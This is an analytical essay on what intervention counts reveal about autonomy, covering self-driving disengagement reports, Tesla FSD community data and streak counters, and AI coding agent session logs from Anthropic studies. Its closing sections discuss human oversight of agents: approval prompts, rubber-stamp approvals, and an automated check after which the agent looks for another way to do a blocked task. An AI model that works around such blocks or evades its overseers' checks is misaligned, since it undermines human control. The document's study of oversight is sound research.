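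Zoox drove 3.2 times as far per disengagement as Waymo. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for this difference, since the 95 per cent interval for the ratio is roughly 2 to 5. But the difference doesn't justify ranking Zoox's system above Waymo's, because the reports leave out Waymo's commercial service. Waymo's remaining test miles probably include many on new routes or with new software. Zoox had no deployment permit, so its routine driving was still counted.

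Comparing a company with its own past is only slightly safer. In the previous year, Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles, with an interval of about 1,690 to 2,500. That is far from the 2025 interval. Consumer Watchdog treats the decline as a sign that Nuro isn't ready for the robotaxi service that Uber plans, and the company ought to explain it. But as with Waymo's fall in 2021, the totals can't show whether the system got worse.

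Waymo's history is a good reason for caution about such trends, because its disengagement rate reflected none of the company's progress between 2020 and 2025. Its 2025 figure of 19,234 is lower than its 2020 figure, although the difference is barely small enough to be chance. Over the same period, the company went from testing to driving tens of millions of miles in California without anyone at the wheel.

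### Whether disengagements predict crashes

A disengagement rate would be more useful to a safety regulator if companies with more disengagements per mile also tended to have more crashes per mile. Several studies of California's data seem to test this but measure something else.

Dixit and colleagues studied 460,097 miles up to November 2015 and found a correlation of 0.73 between a company's monthly miles and its monthly accidents, and 0.98 between the running totals. Neither figure involves disengagements, and the higher one is almost guaranteed because running totals can only rise, whatever they count. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, used a longer record and found a correlation of 0.986 between running totals, which has the same weakness. They acknowledge that the relationship may seem evident, and use it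 to look for a future plateau in accidents.

Other studies divide disengagements by accidents. Banerjee and colleagues found one accident for every 127 disengagements, while Ward cites one for every 178 from Favarò, Eurich and Nader's *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018). If disengagements predicted accidents consistently, this ratio would be similar across companies. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, it was 18 for Waymo, 20 for Cruise, 135 for Nissan and 572 for Delphi. The Nissan and Delphi ratios rest on one accident each, but the companies with no accidents are stronger evidence against a consistent ratio. Mercedes-Benz reported 1,360 disengagements and Bosch 2,067. At Waymo's ratio, they would have had about 73 and 111 accidents, in fewer than 2,500 miles of driving each.

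The ratio also depends on which companies are in the data. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, running to November 2018, with 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or 1,289 disengagements per crash. Two companies filed about 147,000 of those disengagements. Removing their disengagements but keeping all the crashes would lower the ratio to about 104.

The crashes help explain why the link is so weak. Favarò and colleagues examined 26 accidents up to March 2017 and found that the test car was not at fault in 22. Most were rear-end collisions, often with the test car standing still. Of the 26 cars, 16 were in autonomous mode, 4 were in manual mode, and 6 had just been switched out of autonomous mode by the driver. The system had not disengaged by itself in any of them. A driver who is about to be hit from behind at a red light has little reason to take over and often no time,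 so that sort of accident adds nothing to the disengagement count.

Later data show a closer, though not simple, connection between disengagements and crashes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found 41 crashes involving disengagements in reports from 2015 to 2019. Operators initiated 19 of these disengagements as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. Some appeared in the collision reports but not the disengagement reports, so the published rate could omit even a disengagement that ended in a crash.

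A low number of crashes after takeovers does not show that disengagements are harmless. Test drivers take over to prevent accidents, and the low number may only mean that they are good at it. DEKRA's *many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* summarises later research under a heading that denies any greater risk of accidents due to disengagement, but the relevant risk for a driverless car is that of an accident when nobody is there to take over.

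Google's early simulations come closer to measuring this. Its replays predicted contact in 13 of the 69 safety takeovers, or one every 33,000 miles. Over the same period, its cars had nine accidents, or one every 47,000 miles, and Dixit and colleagues found that other drivers were at fault in all of them. If the replays were right, removing the test drivers would have more than doubled the number of collisions. The replays predicted no contact in the other 56 takeovers, so the total of 69 would have been a poor forecast of collisions by itself.

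Comparing disengagements with human crashes is misleading. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest disengagement rate of 2019 as 76 per million miles, against an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars in the United States. It suggests that a safety requirement based on the disengagement rate might look feasible, but warns that reporting practices differ and that the threshold for an automatic disengagement may change.

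### Measuring safety from crashes

The obvious alternative is to count crashes, but that takes a great many miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. This is the rule of three applied to deaths instead of disengagements. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

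In 2016, Kalra and Paddock expected existing test fleets to need tens or even hundreds of years to prove their safety this way. Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles by September 2026, so its crash record is far more useful than its disengagement rate. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* that nobody yet knows whether autonomous vehicles in general are safer than people. That caution applies more to deaths, and to companies with short records, than to injuries in Waymo's cars.

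Crash rates can mislead in the same ways as disengagement rates. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that autonomous cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. The upper figure is for Cruise. They divided a typical car's disengagement rate by the company's disengagements per accident, which gives one accident every 113 miles. Dividing Cruise's 10,015 miles by its 14 accidents gives one every 715. Favarò and colleagues found only two Cruise accidents up to March 2017, so most of the 14 probably happened after the mileage data ended. Two accidents would mean one every 5,000 miles, or about 100 times the human rate that Banerjee and colleagues used. Even this comparison is unfair to Cruise, since companies had to report minor bumps that human drivers rarely report.

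The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, faced similar problems with national crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records before comparing crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. They had usable mileage data only for Waymo, because other companies released few or no figures. California's new reports may help, since companies there must now submit both collision and mileage data.

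A company about to remove its first test driver does not yet have a driverless record. Waymo collected its own by running driverless cars, many of them carrying passengers. Before that point, a company has to rely on simulation, closed tracks and drives with someone at the wheel, who usually takes over in the most dangerous moments.

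## Separating the machine from the person supervising it

*'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, Texas, tried to cross a railway line as a train approached, and the safety monitor on board had to stop it. That takeover required both a mistake by the car and a person who noticed it in time. If the monitor had not noticed, the log would have shown no takeover, even if there had been a collision.

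An intervention rate therefore describes a machine and its supervisor together. A simple model shows what each contributes:

$$\text{observed interventions} = cN + U$$

*N* is the number of errors that require a person to act, *c* is the share of them that the supervisor catches, and *U* is the number of unnecessary interventions. The supervisor misses the other (1 − *c*)*N* errors or reacts too late, and the intervention count excludes them. Many of these errors do no harm, because the road happens to be empty or another driver brakes.

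In this invented example, a test fleet drives 100,000 miles a year, and its miles per intervention double from the first year to the second. The last two rows give two possible explanations.

| | Errors needing a person | Caught | Unnecessary interventions | Total interventions | Miles per intervention | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
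| Second year: same car, less attentive drivers | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 | 60 |
| Second year: better car, equally attentive drivers | 44 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 2,000 | 4 |

The company would publish the same figure in either case, although one fleet misses 15 times as many errors as the other. More miles or a narrower confidence interval would not distinguish the two fleets. Under the same model, a company that replaced tired drivers with alert ones would report a worse rate for the same car.

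Better software can make supervisors less attentive. A long-time user of Tesla's system writes in Electrek that they often travel hundreds of miles without having to intervene and have become more complacent as a result, despite having warned others about this for over a decade. Researchers have discussed the problem since the 1980s as one of the "ironies of automation": the less often a machine fails, the less reason people have to stay alert. Suppose the fleet's errors halve from 100 to 50, but its drivers now catch only 60 per cent of them instead of 90. With the same 10 unnecessary interventions, total interventions fall from 100 to 40. The published figure improves by a factor of 2.5, yet missed errors double from 10 to 20.

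### How Tesla owners count disengagements

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes in customers' cars, but it is a Level 2 system, so the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla records these takeovers but has published very little about them. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* notes that the company's monthly updates in late 2024 gave improvements in miles between disengagements as multiples, such as "4x", without the underlying figures. The updates soon stopped. Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents evidence for the system's approval in Europe, mentions "disengagement rate improvements" but cites a study that contains only data on driver fatigue.

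The best-known public figures come from volunteers. Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester, runs the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla owners. As Hetzner explains, contributors log problems on the car's screen during a drive and upload them later. The FSD Community Tracker sorts events as follows:

| Category | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical disengagement | The driver takes over because of a safety issue | Avoiding an accident, a red light the car would run, driving on the wrong side of the road |
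| Non-critical disengagement | The driver takes over for another reason | Wrong lane, trouble merging, courtesy to another driver |
| Intervention | A small input that does not count as a disengagement | Tapping the accelerator, using the scroll wheel or turn signal |
| Other event | The driver reports something on the screen without intervening | None given |

"Intervention" has a much narrower meaning here than in the model above, which would count the disengagements as interventions too. News reports use "critical intervention" for what the tracker defines as a critical disengagement.

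These definitions depend heavily on the driver's judgment. Pressing the accelerator is a disengagement if the car has braked hard for no reason and the driver needs to avoid a rear-end collision, but a light tap to get the car moving is only an intervention. Two owners could reasonably classify the same press differently. The tracker also has no independent observer who could settle whether a driver who braked at a junction prevented an accident.

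Contributors also have reasons to care about their results. Hetzner reports that the tracker recognises its top contributors every week, which makes it a friendly competition. The tracker's glossary describes a ranking by the share of drives without a disengagement, for those with more than 1,000 miles on a version. If this ranks contributors, as it appears to, someone could climb it by taking over less often or by not reporting some takeovers.

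### Tesla's miles per critical disengagement

The tracker's main figure has changed enormously since the start of 2025:

| Date | FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | v13.2 | 724 | Highway |
| January 2025 | v13.2 | 40 | City |
| July 2025 | v13.2.9 | About 340 | City and highway |
| October 2025 | v14.1, at its peak | 4,109 | City |
| After the v14.2 release | v14.2 | 809 | City |
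| June 2026 | v14 overall | About 1,950 | City and highway |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the highway figure of 724 miles, up from 85 with the various v12.5 builds, as "what exponential improvement looks like". But Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, points out that the city figure had risen only from 21 miles to 40. Some v12.5 builds also predated Tesla's switch to a neural network for highway driving, so the comparison included an older kind of software. Electrek called Musk's use of the highway figure misleading.

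The city figure of 40 miles is odd too. One later estimate puts about 62 per cent of the tracker's miles in cities. With that mix, January's two figures would give one critical disengagement every 62 miles, yet Electrek found an average of over 500 miles for the v13.2 builds before v13.2.9. City driving may have improved very quickly, or the early figure may have been based on few miles or included non-critical disengagements.

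The fall from over 500 miles between critical disengagements to about 340 with v13.2.9 is probably too large to be due to chance, since Electrek's totals imply roughly 100 critical disengagements behind each figure. The system may have regressed, as Electrek concluded, but the figure would also have fallen if contributors had become quicker to take over or to call a takeover critical.

There was much less early data for v14. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement from just over 4,000 miles of driving, or five or six disengagements. The city figure then reached 4,109 miles with v14.1 and dropped to 809 after v14.2 came out. A financial analyst interpreted the drop as a sharp decline in safety.

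### What Roth's analysis tests

In 2026, Dominik Roth extracted the data behind the tracker's charts and tested whether the drop came from an influx of inexperienced drivers, worse software, or a peak based on too little driving. In his data, the peak for v14.1 was 9,300 city miles instead of 4,109. The peak was probably never a good baseline, because it can more than double depending on when or how someone extracts it.

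Inexperienced drivers are a plausible cause, because v14.1 went only to early-access users, whereas v14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars. New users might take over more often even if the software was just as good. Roth used the tracker's filter to exclude anyone with less than 50 miles, which changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point on any version. Roth concluded that new users did not explain the overall drop.

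The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changes even when the rate changes a lot. If a typical drive is ten miles long, one critical disengagement every 4,109 miles leaves about 99.8 per cent of drives without one, and one every 809 miles leaves about 98.8 per cent. The fivefold drop in miles between critical disengagements therefore lowers the share by only one percentage point, so a difference of half a point could account for much of the drop. The filter also includes people who have driven only 60 miles, who have little experience supervising the system.

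To test whether the software had got worse, Roth compared individual testers' results across versions. Of 387 testers in the data, only 17 had usable results for both v13 and v14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or stayed level. Comparing testers with themselves removes many differences between drivers, but this comparison covers the change from v13 to v14, while the drop occurred between v14.1 and v14.2. It is also valid only if each tester was as attentive with v14 as with v13, which is doubtful if v14 needed help less often.

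Roth's best-supported explanation is that the peak was unreliable. The v14.1 figure came from a small group of early users, and its confidence interval was extremely wide. As owners drove more miles, the figure settled at roughly 1,500 to 2,000. Roth also found a real problem in one build, v14.3.2, which raised the number of disengagements overall but not the number of critical ones. v14.3.3 seems to have begun to fix the problem.

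None of the three tests checks whether drivers missed errors. In Roth's data, a tester who overlooked two dangerous errors would have the same clean record as one whose car made none. Roth notes that 76 per cent of tester records for v14 contain no critical disengagement, and treats this as a sign of very reliable software. But at an average of one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, 76 per cent of testers would have none after driving about 535 miles each.

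Roth forecasts that around 2031 FSD will reach the reliability at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. Roth puts that threshold at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, or 48,000 miles on the tracker's mix of roads, and extends the tracker's past trend until it reaches that figure. If owners catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, the tracker will reach the threshold before the cars are as reliable as Waymo's were. The threshold also comes from Waymo's trained test drivers, who worked under different reporting rules from Tesla's volunteers.

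### A counter for miles without an intervention

In May 2026, with FSD v14.3.3, Tesla began showing on the car's screen how far it had driven since the last intervention. Tesla's app also displayed the owner's longest streak. Tesla Oracle (2026), a Tesla news site, explains that the count restarts when the driver takes the steering wheel, brakes or uses the accelerator for safety reasons. By June, some cars displayed digital confetti when a streak reached 250, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026).

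Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that the counter "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". The worry is reasonable because braking unnecessarily ends the streak just as braking to prevent a crash does, and drivers with longer streaks have more to lose. A driver at 4,990 miles who isn't sure whether the car has detected a pedestrian has a reason to wait another second, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres.

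In the model, the counter could reduce both unnecessary and necessary interventions. Cutting unnecessary ones would usually be harmless and might make the rate a better measure of the car, but having fewer necessary ones would make the car look better while making it more dangerous. A rise in the average streak after May 2026 could come from either effect, or from the software improvements in the same update.

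Tesla could distinguish some of these causes with its own records. The software should drive no differently at mile 249 of a streak than at mile 251, so takeovers per mile should be about the same on both sides of a milestone. If the rate fell just before 250 or 1,000 miles and jumped just after, drivers were probably avoiding takeovers to get the confetti. Tesla doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

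One owner's streaks show how hard these figures are to interpret. David Moss, who sells laser-scanning equipment, drove from California to South Carolina without an intervention, and Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents the trip as a demonstration of the system's reliability. His streak ended after 12,961 miles in January 2026, when he took over in snow and severe cold in Wisconsin, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *FSD连续行驶2万英里全程无接管，特斯拉车主达成新纪录* (2026). His next streak passed 20,000 miles in July, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, and 25,000 by August 10, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026).

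An outside database took Moss's mileage and takeovers directly from the car's telemetry, which makes it much harder to leave out a takeover than in a volunteer's report. The data can show that nobody intervened, but not whether an intervention was needed.

At the tracker's average for v14, the chance of driving a given 25,000 miles without a critical disengagement would be about 1 in 370,000. Few owners drive that far with FSD, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Moss's long trips across the United States and Canada probably included a lot of easy highway driving, and later versions may be better than the v14 average. Moss may also take over less readily than the tracker's contributors, although ending a streak of nearly 13,000 miles by taking over in the snow is some evidence of caution. The longest streak by any owner isn't an estimate of how far other people's cars can go.

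### Tesla's evidence that drivers stay alert

Tesla argues that its owners supervise well. A cabin camera monitors the driver, and the car gives increasingly urgent warnings to anyone who stops paying attention, then slows to a halt if the driver does not respond. Tesla examined 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America in late 2025 and found that the car had issued an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 per cent of them. On highways, the monitoring system detected signs of fatigue about a third as often per mile with FSD as in manual driving.

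Tesla also tracked where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With FSD on, about 92 per cent of drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before the car crossed the line. In manual driving, 91 per cent did so for lane changes to the left and 81 per cent for those to the right. The drivers were Tesla's engineering drivers, although the company says drives with untrained people gave consistent results.

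This is decent evidence that most drivers are awake and looking around, which some critics of the system doubt. The Next Web reports that the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, has urged EU countries to take a precautionary approach because drivers may rely on FSD too much. But a driver can look at the road and still fail to notice that the car has misread a sign, or notice and decide to wait another second before taking over, and neither mistake would necessarily trigger a warning.

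Tesla's collision data are better evidence on this point. Minor collisions with FSD fell by about 40 per cent on each of three types of non-highway road between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. If the cars had stayed the same while drivers stopped catching dangerous errors, collisions per mile should have risen. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, so a last-moment takeover doesn't remove the collision from the total. The software therefore seems likely to have improved over that period.

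The collision data can't show how many errors drivers missed, because most missed errors don't end in a crash. Tesla also acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day across its fleet. The data end in October 2025, more than six months before the streak counter was introduced, so they don't show whether the counter has changed how people drive.

Tesla says that the driver's ability to take over contributes to FSD's safety record, and that judging the system's safety only by how it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". That is a fair defence of a supervised system, but it also means that a low collision rate with FSD and Moss's trip are both weak evidence of how the same car would drive with nobody watching.

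### Estimating the errors that supervisors miss

A company can reduce differences between its supervisors by training them and giving them fixed rules. Tesla did this between June and November 2025, when certified drivers repeated set routes in six European cities. Each junction, crossing or similar feature was a separate test. The car passed if it got through safely and legally without a disengagement, and failed if the driver judged a disengagement necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

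FSD passed 99 per cent of about 233,000 tests and failed 2,267, none of which Tesla classed as safety-critical. Tesla's route lengths and numbers of runs imply about 14,200 miles of driving, or one failed test every 6 miles. There may have been fewer disengagements than failed tests, because a single takeover at a junction with traffic lights could fail two tests. The routes were also designed to include many difficult features. Still, a 99 per cent pass rate gives a very different impression from a failure every 6 miles, and neither resembles the volunteers' average of one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles.

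Repeating a route under the same rules makes it easier to attribute a change in the intervention rate to the software. But the driver still has to judge which interventions are necessary, and can miss an error. Tesla trains its European engineering drivers to use the system with as little human input as possible, and says this makes other measurements from those cars reflect FSD's true performance. The instruction should reduce unnecessary takeovers, but it could also delay necessary ones. Even a perfect result from trained employees wouldn't show how well owners supervise the system when they are tired.

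Replaying takeovers in simulation, as Google did, can help identify the unnecessary ones. However, replays that start from a takeover can't reveal errors that nobody reacted to. An evaluator has to examine the miles driven without a takeover to find those.

Independent reviewers could watch recordings from a random sample of those miles. In the invented fleet, a sample of 10,000 miles would contain about six missed errors if the drivers had become inattentive, but probably none if the car had improved. At an average of 30 mph, the sample would be about 333 hours of video. Software could save time by picking out suspicious moments, but if it is similar to the software in the car, it may overlook the same things. The reviewers will miss some errors too, so their count is a minimum.

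Reviewers can also check the takeovers, provided they don't know what the driver did. The evaluator should stop each recording just before the takeover, and stop recordings of uneventful driving at random moments, so that the ending doesn't reveal whether the driver took over. The reviewers then decide whether a person needed to act. However, the recording may not show everything the driver could see, such as a cyclist over one shoulder.

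Planting errors measures the supervisors directly. The evaluator makes the car do something wrong on a closed track or in a simulator and records whether the driver reacts in time. Suppose each driver group in the invented second year faces 20 planted errors. At their usual rates, the inattentive drivers would catch 8 and the attentive ones 18. Dividing the 40 necessary interventions by these shares gives an estimate of the total number of errors:

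| | Planted errors caught | Estimated share caught (95% interval) | Estimated total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attentive drivers | 8 of 20 | 40% (19% to 64%) | 100 (63 to 209) |
| Attentive drivers | 18 of 20 | 90% (68% to 99%) | 44 (40 to 59) |

Twenty tests are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to tell the two explanations apart. The method assumes that drivers catch planted errors as often as real ones. They may catch more of the planted ones if they know that a test is coming, or if the evaluator plants only obvious mistakes. On public roads, the evaluator could plant only harmless errors, such as a wrong turn, and a driver who notices those may not notice that the car is about to run a red light.

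A company that uses these methods should publish missed errors alongside interventions. The inattentive fleet would then report 50 interventions in 100,000 miles, of which 40 were necessary, and an estimated 60 missed errors. The tracker already lets drivers report an event without intervening, so they can record errors they noticed and let pass, but not errors they never noticed. Drivers also need to know that they won't be punished for admitting they reacted late.

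Scoring the car by all its errors, whether or not the driver caught them, would also remove much of the incentive to delay a takeover. Waiting might preserve a driver's streak without takeovers, but it wouldn't improve the car's score, because any error a reviewer found would count either way.

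## Counting interventions in the work of AI agents

The program that runs a coding agent can record every command, question and reply, so analysts don't have to rely on people to report when they intervened. But the records contain so many kinds of human input that analysts can get different intervention counts from the same session, depending on which kinds they include.

### What a session log contains

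An agent session consists of turns. A turn starts when a person sends a message and ends when the agent stops, because it has finished, has a question or the person has interrupted it. During a turn, the agent makes tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. In this invented session, a developer wants an agent to fix a bug:

| Log entry | Tool calls | What an analyst can count |
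|---|---|---|
| The developer describes the bug | 0 | Start of the first turn |
| The agent searches the code and reads files | 7 | Actions without human input |
| The agent proposes running the tests, and the developer permits it | 1 | Approval |
| The agent starts reading unrelated files, and the developer stops it and names the right folder | 4 | Interruption, start of the second turn |
| The agent pauses to ask which date format customers use, and the developer answers | 0 | Clarification request, start of the third turn |
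| The agent proposes two edits, and the developer permits both | 2 | Two approvals |
| The agent reports that it has finished, and the developer replies that a test still fails | 0 | Correction, start of the fourth turn |
| The agent proposes another edit, the developer permits it, and the test passes | 1 | Approval |

The session has 4 turns, 15 tool calls and 7 interventions in the broad sense. An analyst who counts only interruptions gets 1. If the developer had turned off the approval prompts, the broad count would have been 3 for the same work.

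Analysts also have to decide when several inputs count as one intervention. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts only comments that mention the agent by name, and groups all the comments that precede one agent session into a single intervention. Ten faults reported together therefore count as one intervention, but as ten if the reviewer waits for each fix before reporting the next. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the Claude Code data from companies don't even show whether a person interrupted the agent or just gave it more information.

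### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which serves agents that other companies have built. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and one of its analyses covers 500,000 sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, but it can't reliably link them into sessions, so it can't calculate interventions per task for those agents.

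The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic argues that better models alone didn't cause the rise, because the figure rose smoothly instead of jumping with each release. This is suggestive, but the curve is a seven-day average and people don't all switch to a new model on the same day, so some jumps could have been blurred. Jellyfish Research did find a jump in its 99.9th percentile, which was 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and went above 150 soon after the release of Opus 4.7, before settling near 90.

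Turn length is an awkward measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a long turn may contain little work. One agent in Jellyfish Research's sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, propose an index of AI use at work that excludes idle time, but a slow agent would still score as more autonomous than a fast one.

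Jellyfish Research also reports that people were involved for at most 30 per cent of the time in 83 per cent of the longest turns. The same was true of 9 per cent of ordinary turns. The difference follows almost by definition, because a turn ends when the user steps in, so only turns that people leave alone can become long.

The figures most like an intervention rate come from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The two results are more convincing together than alone, because if employees had merely stopped checking the agent's work, interventions would have fallen but the success rate would probably not have doubled. However, Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks.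 Employees could also have lowered the average by splitting their work into more, shorter sessions.

The post doesn't define an intervention, but its figures can be compared with those of an earlier internal study. Anthropic (2025) examined 200,000 of its employees' Claude Code transcripts and found that human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. The post reports an average of 5.4 interventions for August. If the two studies sampled similar sessions, the post's count must include something besides messages, most likely approvals, and part of the fall in that count could come from employees switching off approval prompts.

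The earlier study is also evidence that the trend is real. Over six months, the longest run of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Easier work therefore doesn't explain why employees stepped in less.

### Why approvals and interruptions disagree

As Claude Code users gain experience, they roughly double both their use of full auto-approval and their rate of interruptions, so autonomy rises by the first measure and falls by the second.

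Both changes can come from a single change in how people supervise. Suppose an agent attempts the same 20 actions for two users, and one of the actions is a mistake. The new user reviews each action before it runs, approving 19 and refusing the mistake, which counts as 20 responses to prompts and no interruptions. The experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when the mistake appears, which counts as one interruption and no approvals.

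Adding the two kinds of input gives 20 for the new user and 1 for the experienced one. By this total, the agent worked far more independently for the experienced user. This is probably the better reading of Anthropic's data too, because a user can give many approvals in one turn. However, the total leaves out the experienced user's attention while watching, and reading every line as it appears may be more work than clicking "approve" 20 times.

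The curves may also exaggerate the effect of experience. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. Anthropic says that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action.

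### Why agents stop and why people stop them

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect test results or other details for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
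| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the largest group of interruptions clearly concerns what the agent knew or got wrong. At least 19 per cent happened because people had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds, and people would still have interrupted a perfect agent in most of those cases. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion that frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring, since a person who stops an agent because it has already been useful isn't necessarily watching for mistakes.

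Some of the agent's stops are equally poor evidence of its limits. Whether an agent has to ask for a missing password depends on what access the user has set up, and a more capable model would need the password too.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

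*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found the opposite order, with users stopping the agent more often than it stopped itself. It collected almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, which the researchers found surprisingly low, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. These developers may work differently from Anthropic's wider user base, and the data run to September 2026, by which time newer models had appeared. The two studies may also differ in when they count the end of a turn as a question. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, it isn't safe to assume that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it.

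After about 46 per cent of prompts in the same data, users rejected the result, corrected it or reported that it didn't work. Baumann and colleagues count these replies separately from interruptions because the agent had already stopped. Adding them raises the share of turns with human resistance from 4.5 per cent to about 50 per cent, so an analyst who counts only interruptions misses most of the correcting that people do. A language model classified the replies, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is too large to come from a few misclassified messages.

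Users make some corrections outside the conversation. They deleted or didn't keep about 30 per cent of the code that agents produced. An agent could finish without interruption and still leave its user with hours of cleanup, which a session log would not record as an intervention.

On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The rate may be lower for complex tasks because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is tedious. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so the 67 per cent doesn't mean that a third of complex tasks ran without human help. A person could redirect an agent at a few crucial moments and have no part in most of its actions.

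Both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The classifications can also miss human involvement, since a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A lawyer checking a contract written by an agent may need to redo much of the work, so supervision of legal work could develop differently.

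The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is there to respond. They exclude agents that run on a schedule or inside other software, and people presumably interrupt those agents least.

### When a default setting changes the count

Claude Code used to require user approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Manual approvals return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

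Approvals per session should therefore have fallen sharply in August, even for people who used the same model on the same kind of work. The fall would be an increase in realised autonomy, but not evidence of a more capable agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can vary by task, tool and organisation. An analyst comparing intervention rates across 2026 needs to know those settings as well as the model version.

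The approvals that disappeared may not have involved much human judgement. Users had approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The percentage alone doesn't prove this, because careful reviewers would also approve 97 per cent of actions if 97 per cent were fine. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A hundred approved commands and one rejected plan might be counted as 101 interventions, even though the rejection could easily have affected the work more than all the approvals combined.

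Many users had already stopped approving commands one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point turned them off or told the software not to ask again about commands. Unless a company records these choices along with approvals, it can't tell whether an agent needed no permission or its user got tired of giving it.

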